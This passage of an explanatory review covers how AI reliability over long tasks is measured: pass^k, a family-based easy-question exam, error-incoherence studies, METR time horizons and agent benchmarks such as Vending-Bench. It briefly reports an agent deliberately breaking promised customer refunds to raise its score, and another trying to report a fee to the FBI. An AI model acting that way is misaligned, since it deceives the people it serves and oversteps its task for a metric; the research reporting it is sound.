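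In the revised study, models had to track four objects through a series of swaps. Across 22 models with reasoning off, the number of swaps a model could track correlated with its counting capacity at 0.66. Without the five Claude models, the correlation fell to 0.31, so the link may mostly reflect differences between developers. Reasoning made a large difference to tracking, unlike counting. It improved results in 12 of 13 models, with a median gain of 4.6 times, because a model can reread the swaps and work out the positions again. Most long work is more like tracking swaps than counting identical symbols, since files, names and dates give a model something to refer back to. The counting limit is probably close to a worst case for this reason.

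## Studies that ask the same question many times

The counting limits that Dai and Fan measured varied noticeably between runs of the same model, so one run only weakly predicts the next. An average over many questions doesn't show this variation, so researchers have to ask each question many times to measure it.

### One success or every success

Pass@k (at least one of *k* tries succeeds) and pass^k (all of them do) both follow from *p*, the chance of success on a single try. If the tries are independent, then

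*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

*pass^k = p^k*

At 90% per try, at least one of four tries will almost certainly succeed, but all four will succeed only 66% of the time.

| Chance of success per try | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | above 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | above 99.99% | 96% | 85% |

These formulas describe a single question. Over a whole benchmark, the result also depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 66%. A model that always fails the same tenth of the questions and always gets the rest right scores 90% on both. The gap between pass@k and pass^k, which is 34 points for the first model and zero for the second, is therefore a rough measure of inconsistency.

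The usual way to estimate pass^k from a few tries is to calculate the share of all possible sets of k tries in which every answer is right. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, the six tries contain 15 different sets of four, and five of those sets avoid the one error, so the estimate of pass^4 is a third. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48%, but this method's estimates are too high on average.

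Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for agents in 2024 with tau-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles simulated customer service requests while following a company's rules. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try. It succeeded on all eight tries for less than a quarter of the retail tasks.

### Easy questions in families of four

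Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied the same idea to questions that most people find easy. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family starts from one question and adds three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one example, the model gets a picture of a neon sign and has to list the color of the third letter of each word. The models work without tools, so a harness can't make up for their mistakes.

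Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try and could solve every family at least once, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families under the 16-answer rule.

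The gap is real, but smaller than the single-try scores would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have passed about 70% of families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small share of them. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks as its errors compound. At a constant 97% per step, it would have failed most tasks by the 23rd step. But when errors cluster, a model could go on much longer in a task made up of steps it handles well, and could fail almost at once in a task that repeats one of its weak spots.

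The weaker models also fell short mainly in consistency. Kelly and colleagues compare 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in detail. Each model solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, but the share it solved every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% across models. Even the lowest score doesn't imply a very low average, because a model that was right 90% of the time on every prompt would solve about 19% of families every time.

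### What the exam can show about size

The 18 models include frontier models and cheaper "fast-tier" ones. Fast models are usually smaller, so a large difference between the tiers would fit the weak scale view. But the companies don't publish these models' sizes, and the tiers may also differ in training and in how much the models reason before they answer.

A company's flagship isn't always its most reliable model. In Faisal's list, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores lower than Gemini 4 Neon on single tries. Carbon passed 80.5% of families, the lowest among the top five. OpenAI's two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are half a point apart on single tries. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families. With 136 families, chance alone could move a score near 80% by up to about seven points either way, so small differences between companies mean little.

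An older study, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, compared several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, whose sizes were better known. They tested the models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, sorted by how hard people find them. Larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right but still failed some of the easiest questions. They also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided answering. Rewording a question affected the newer models less, but still mattered for some questions. These models came before reasoning models, so the study is more useful as history than as a description of current systems.

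### How the easy questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models fail, so Google's exam can't show how often models fail easy questions in general. They drew up a list of basic skills from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions for each skill. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tried each question four times, and a question was included only if this produced at least one error. It also had to be simple to explain, easy to relate to and surprising when a leading model got it wrong.

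The filter can let in questions that the models almost always answer correctly. If all five models were right 99% of the time on some question, their 20 combined tries would still include at least one error 18% of the time, so some questions probably got in because of a single unlucky answer. The choice of models could also matter a little. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question that only OpenAI's models tend to get wrong had fewer chances to get onto the exam.

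Nor are the questions trivial for people. At least three of four human raters answered each starting question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the top five models. A person who had to get 16 answers right in a row would presumably slip sometimes too. (People at least tend to know when they are tired.)

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, so most of the errors don't involve losing track of state. Images appear in 79 of the 136 families. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped far less with these visual problems than with text and symbols. The exam is good evidence that high single-try accuracy can hide inconsistency, but weaker evidence about how inconsistent text-only models are.

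### Bias and variance

Pass^k shows how often a model fails to repeat a success. It doesn't distinguish a model that makes the same mistake each time from one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele and colleagues measured this difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

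A simplified case shows how the ratio behaves. Give each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0, and use squared error. If a model gets a question right with probability *p*, its average score is *p*, and

*error = 1 − p*

*bias² = (1 − p)²*

*variance = p(1 − p)*

*error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p*

On a single question, then, error-incoherence equals accuracy.

| Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
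|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The ratio describes only the mix of errors that remain, so a model that improves from 50% to 99% on this question looks almost twice as "incoherent", even though its users will see far fewer errors and much less variation.

Over several questions, error-incoherence can rise or fall as average accuracy improves. Suppose a small model is right half the time on one question and never on another, so its average accuracy is 25% and its error-incoherence is 0.17. A larger model that is always right on the first question and never on the second has an average accuracy of 50% and an error-incoherence of 0. Another larger model that is right half the time on both has the same average accuracy but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

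The simplified case applies directly to the paper's experiment on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. Hägele and colleagues ran each of 500 tasks 30 times, scored each unit test (an automatic check of one piece of the program) as passed or failed, and used squared error.

For multiple-choice questions, their main measure instead uses *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which quantifies how far one set of probabilities is from another. They asked the leading models to give a probability for each option and compared the probabilities from different runs. The error on a run is −ln of the probability given to the right option, as with pretraining loss. Suppose there are two options, and a model gives the right one 90% on one run and 10% on the next. Its average error is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.42. If it had given the right option 50% both times,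 its error would have been 0.69, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence would have been 0, so a model that is consistently unsure counts as perfectly coherent.

Hägele and colleagues then add up the variance over all questions and divide the sum by the total error, so the questions with the largest errors count most. They report similar trends with squared error, so the findings don't seem to depend much on the choice of measure.

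### Longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors

The study sampled at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it used 10 different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. The variance on these benchmarks therefore reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as random choices of words.

The leading models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. It also rose with the number of actions the models took on SWE-bench.

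Models make more mistakes on harder questions, which led critics to call this result trivial, but more mistakes don't automatically raise the ratio. In the simplified case, a harder question lowers accuracy and therefore lowers error-incoherence. Part of the rise could come from models guessing more when questions are hard. Under squared error, a model that picks at random among four options has a ratio of 0.5, while a model that always picks the same wrong option has a ratio of 0.

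To separate reasoning length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They split each question's runs into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning. SWE-bench runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

This is better evidence, but it still doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. As another critic pointed out, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make almost any option look plausible. The pattern could then come mostly from the questions rather than the models. A model might also reason for longer on the runs where it happens to be confused.

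When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This also counts against the simple explanation that longer reasoning by itself causes error-incoherence. The reduction was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget lets models go back and correct more errors, but the companies don't publish how these budgets work.

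### The mixed effect of size

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

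The two parts of the error, bias and variance, explain the difference. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but much more slowly on hard ones, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error there. GPQA gave a similar result. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The ratio can rise even when larger models vary less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, and a larger one has 0.1 for both. The ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.5, although the variance halves. Hägele and colleagues state that both bias and variance fall as models grow. These results therefore support the weak scale view. They count against the strong scale view only to the extent that variance on hard questions falls too slowly to disappear, and tests that stop at 32 billion parameters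 can't show whether it does.

Results from other model families are no clearer. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest. For Llama 3, it did not rise even on the hardest group. One critic argued that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments, and that the paper was selective in emphasizing that larger models are "more incoherent". The team replied that the conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets. The team's summary now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which seems right.

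The Qwen3 results also suggest that size and training increase each other's effects. Accuracy rose more steeply with size among models that reasoned than among the base and instruction-trained versions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers read those versions' answers from their probabilities without letting them write anything. Still, an estimate of how much size contributes may depend heavily on whether the models can reason.

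### A model trained to find the lowest point

Deployed models differ in many ways besides size, so Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with four variables. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others, which made the route to the bottom harder to follow.

The experiment worked as follows:

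1. An ordinary program generated 20,000 paths towards the lowest point, each with 4,096 small steps.
2. The transformers learned to predict the program's next step from the current position, with all numbers written out as digits.
3. In the test, each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own, each one starting from wherever its earlier steps had led.

Larger models followed the correct path for longer and ended nearer the lowest point. But size reduced bias (how far the average destination was from the right place) much faster than variance (how much individual paths differed). Error-incoherence rose as the models took more steps. It levelled off at a lower value in the smaller models because they got stuck, which reduced their variance.

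The current position is the state in this task, much like the total in a running sum, but here the model is given only its current position and none of its earlier answers. The growing scatter therefore can't come from self-conditioning of the kind that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a history full of mistakes leads the model to make more. A poor step can still leave the model in a position from which it predicts badly.

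This is the study's cleanest test of size because the researchers controlled the training. But "variance" here means variation across 4,096 different starting positions. The transformers always chose their most probable next digit, so rerunning one from the same position would have produced the same path. The result is good evidence that larger models can learn where to go before they learn to get there reliably from everywhere, but it doesn't measure consistency between runs. The models are also thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.

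### The argument over the word "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, which would appear as bias, or it might behave erratically, which would appear as variance. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing the wrong goal. In their example, an AI system meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

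Much of the criticism was about the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent thinker contradicts himself or loses his train of thought, but the technical measure covers neither. A model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its errors are scattered, while a model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. The team accepted that the word had caused confusion and now uses "error-incoherence" in the paper. One of the researchers suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact, and noted that making few errors and making related errors within one run are separate kinds of coherence that the study didn't measure.

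Critics also pointed out that variation can be desirable. A good poker player has to be unpredictable, and a novelist may want ten different openings. The measure makes sense only when a task has a definite right answer, which is why Hägele and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, unit tests and a function with a known lowest point. When they removed the answer options from questions about AI safety, they could still measure how much the answers varied, but bias no longer had a clear meaning.

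The conclusion about dangerous goals is the hardest to defend. In the optimizer experiment, a small model's bias comes from a lack of skill, which critics called a poor stand-in for a capable system with the wrong goal. They also argued that companies are working hard to make models pursue long tasks reliably, which should make them more coherent in the ordinary sense. The team replied that this work reduces total error and doesn't target the balance between bias and variance, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. Both replies are reasonable, but the trends for size are mixed, and none of the models in the study came close to the systems in the prediction. The study is much stronger evidence about how the models of 2025 got hard questions wrong than about those future systems.

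### Averaging several answers

If scatter causes much of the error, combining several answers, called *ensembling*, should help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, as expected in theory for squared error.

In the simplified case, a model with 90% accuracy has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Averaging nine independent scores reduces the variance to 0.01, so the total error falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Further averaging can bring the error close to 0.01 but no lower.

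People who need one answer usually take a majority vote instead. With three independent tries, a vote raises 90% accuracy to 97%. But if a model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers are always the same, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 35%. Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases, even though it makes them less accurate in the second.

This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where voting helped only a little. Combining answers is also harder for an agent, because each try has to start from the same situation. A developer can restore a copy of a program between tries, but can't undo an email the agent has sent to a customer.

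## Benchmarks of long agent tasks

When an agent can't start over, its success depends largely on whether it stays coherent throughout a single attempt. Several benchmarks test this by giving an agent a whole job, such as repairing a program or running a small shop, and grading the result. METR's time horizon is the best known.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

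*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%), and *β* sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance is 80%. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gives METR's original readings for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who wants the agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

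Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate that defines a two-hour horizon therefore reflects differences between tasks more than inconsistency from run to run.

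METR tries to use only tasks that nobody could trivially split up. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. But the time horizon reflects other kinds of difficulty as well as coherence, because a task that takes a person eight hours may also need rarer knowledge or one difficult idea, and an agent that lacks the idea will fail however well it keeps track of its work.

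### From minutes to a working week

The first five rows of this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
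| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the enlarged suite, it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

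The intervals widen because the suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new test suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year.

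The new suite also has open-ended tasks that a program can't mark, and models did worse on these. In one, they had to design evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

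These results are evidence that the horizon depends heavily on the kind of work in the tasks. They don't show a failure of coherence, because a researcher can remember every detail of a project and still propose a dull experiment.

### How firm the numbers are

The human times are the least reliable part of the measurement. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

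*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in these times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that lengthens all the tasks equally raises every model's horizon by the same factor. The horizons themselves could change more. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's first suite and 214 minutes on its second.

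A further problem is that tasks which take people longer aren't always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The two statisticians instead let the data determine the shape:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂ t)*

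In this formula, *p* is the chance of success, *a* is the model's ability, *b* is a slope common to all models, and *f* converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. The function *f* may curve but can't decrease. The more flexible fit predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's method did.

The fitted *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. GPT-4's successors passed through the flat range as their horizons grew to an hour, so the early part of METR's curve makes ability appear to have improved faster than it did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially, and most recent models are well past the flat part.

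It is more doubtful that horizons carry over to other work. METR scores its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' own data on their employees' tasks imply much shorter horizons than METR's trend.

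*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives a sense of how large the difference can be. Its 108 tasks require an agent to operate a computer as an office worker would, and two annotators estimated how long a person would need for each. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting and with up to 500 steps, completed the following shares in full:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% |
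| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% |

Success also declines with task length here, but GPT-5.5 succeeds less than half the time even on the shortest tasks, so it has no 50% horizon in this range. Opus 4.6, an earlier model from another company, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The exact slope of the decline is uncertain because the percentages come from only 15 successes, and a task counted as a success only if every checkpoint was right. The comparison still shows that a horizon depends on the harness and the set of tasks as well as the model.

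### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, its success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

*chance of success = 2^(−t/h)*

Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. The formula is the step-horizon formula with minutes in place of steps, and it predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's first data well.

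GPT-5 does not fit so neatly. Its 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and METR's reading was 25. More generally, success falls steeply among short tasks and then more slowly than a constant rate would predict. Analysts who fitted a more flexible curve,

*chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)*

where *s* sets the time scale, found values of *κ* between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models. A value of 1 would mean a constant rate and a value below 1 a falling one. (GPT-5's two readings give about 0.67.) In 2026 Ord accordingly changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

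If that were true, an agent that got through the first hour of a long task would be less likely to fail in the second. That would be good news, but surprising, because Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate as they worked through the running-sum experiments.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't support the new conclusion either. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them can produce an apparent decline. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, so that success halves with every 10 minutes of length, and half are easy, so that it halves with every 10 hours:

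| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 98% | 61% |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 93% | 47% |
| 120 minutes | under 0.1% | 87% | 44% |

The average success rate drops by 13 points between 10 and 20 minutes and by only about 4 between one hour and two. The drop slows because nearly all the remaining successes by the second hour come from easy tasks, not because the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao proves that whenever *β* in METR's curve is 1 or less, some mixture of constant failure rates reproduces the curve exactly, and so does some mixture of rising rates.

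Repeated runs help to separate these possibilities. In Zhao's model, a task of difficulty *Z* and length *t* has this chance of success:

*p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)*

The exponent *k* describes how the failure rate changes during a task, and the rate rises if *k* is above 1. If one run succeeds with probability *p*, two runs both succeed with probability *p²*. Squaring *p* doubles the quantity in the exponent, as does making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. Two runs on a task should therefore both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This also holds for the average over tasks, whatever the mix of difficulties.

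For four runs the factor is 4^(1/*k*). Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for succeeding in all four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding in one. Solving for *k* gives about 1.6, so under this model agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

Even this assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data can't test. The model also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. To test the first assumption, Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same synthetic problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on these steps was lower in the longer version. The longer version also needed longer lists in its prompt, and these accounted for the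 largest part of the drop, though only about half of it for one of the models. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps still lowered that model's accuracy but made little difference to the other's.

The assumption therefore fails at least on that task, and a longer task can make even the first steps harder. Ord's half-life is still a convenient way to convert roughly between success rates, but nobody has established how an agent's risk of failure changes during a real long task.

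### Why there is no 99% horizon

People who need precision would like to know how long a task can be before an agent fails one time in a hundred. METR doesn't report this because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to design such tasks and to measure how long people take on them. The result would also be sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. If the marking program rejected correct work on even two tasks in a hundred, a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

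GPT-5 illustrates the sensitivity to method. Extending three curves from its published readings gives three very different answers:

| Curve | Implied 99% horizon for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 29 seconds |
| Declining failure rate, *κ* = 0.67 | 14 seconds |

METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown together. That is a reasonable guess about its growth, but the horizon itself could still be very short. On the logistic curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 1/280 of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about eight and a half minutes.

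### Running a business for a year

METR's tasks show little about how an agent loses coherence during a long task. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, designed Vending-Bench in February 2025 to isolate this failure. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It must find suppliers, order stock by email, wait for deliveries, fill the machine and set prices. Each job is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them all over a run of more than 20 million tokens.

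The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model tested had runs that went wrong. Some agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they were still on the way, and then based later decisions on the mistake. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

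The agents in Vending-Bench could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens and had to keep anything older in notes. But Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run failed and when this context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented the failures. They look similar to the failures Sinha and colleagues saw, where agents got stuck building on their own mistakes, though Vending-Bench didn't test for that cause.

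Andon Labs released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers and unhappy customers, and scores agents on their final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,478 that month, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,017 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000, so agents that stayed coherent were still far from running the business well.

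The Opus 4.6 result also shows why a bank balance is an imperfect measure of coherence. Andon Labs found that the model had promised customers refunds and then decided not to pay them. It seems to have kept track of its promises and broken them deliberately, which raised its score.

Two other benchmarks are designed to make length the main source of difficulty. In UltraHorizon (September 2025), agents explore simulated worlds to work out hidden rules, and the longest runs exceed 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls. People scored higher than the agents, which often held on to an early assumption long after they should have dropped it.

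LongCoT, from April 2026, consists of 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, chess and other fields, with no tools or simulated world. Each problem is made up of many connected steps that a leading model can do individually, so a low score is better evidence of trouble with long chains than a failure on one of METR's tasks. When LongCoT was released, GPT-5.2 had the best score, 9.8%. If a problem needed 100 steps in a row, that score would correspond to about 97.7% accuracy per step. OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

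### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary commercial work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. At the time, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

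In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. These results count against forecasts that agents would remain unable to do such projects because they can't stay coherent over long tasks.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from coherence. In the original study, judges found poor quality in about 46% of the failed projects they analyzed, missing or incomplete parts in about 36%, and inconsistencies in about 15%, such as a house whose appearance changed from one drawing to the next. A project could have several of these faults. Inconsistent drawings are failures to keep track of state, and some incomplete deliveries may be failures to stay on course. But an animation whose only fault is that it looks amateurish shows a lack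 of skill, and a model could improve its score a great deal by learning to animate.

### What produced the gains

The models at the top of these rankings differ from their predecessors in scale, reinforcement learning and harnesses, usually all at once. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, notes that a time horizon summarizes a model's performance but doesn't explain how its reasoning breaks down. Some comparisons still narrow down the causes of the improvement.

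Evaluators can hold the harness nearly constant when they compare models. When METR moved its tests from one software system to another, GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. On the newer tasks, three models had almost the same horizons in both systems. These changes are much smaller than the difference between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is about 90 times longer. METR adjusts its harness to suit each model, so harnesses may have contributed to the improvement, but on METR's tasks most of it probably comes from the models.

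Pretraining doesn't seem to explain the longer time horizons either, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz observed that the company's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew about sixtyfold, from 3.5 to 214 minutes. Such a large gain with so little change in perplexity is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents stay on course mainly because they predict text better.

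That leaves later training and written reasoning as the most likely causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets, because developers will no longer be able to scale up that training so quickly.

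Scale may still be a cause, since reinforcement learning adds to training compute and a larger model may learn more from the same training. Developers may also train on tasks that resemble those in the benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. Practice at such contests could therefore have lengthened a model's horizon without making it better at other long tasks.

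As tasks get longer, the horizon may also come to depend less on how long a single model can work coherently. Cotra argues that a project of several months can usually be split into pieces for different people to do separately, unlike an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a project of any size by assigning pieces to others and keeping good records. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might itself take two months.

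## Records of AI agents at work inside companies

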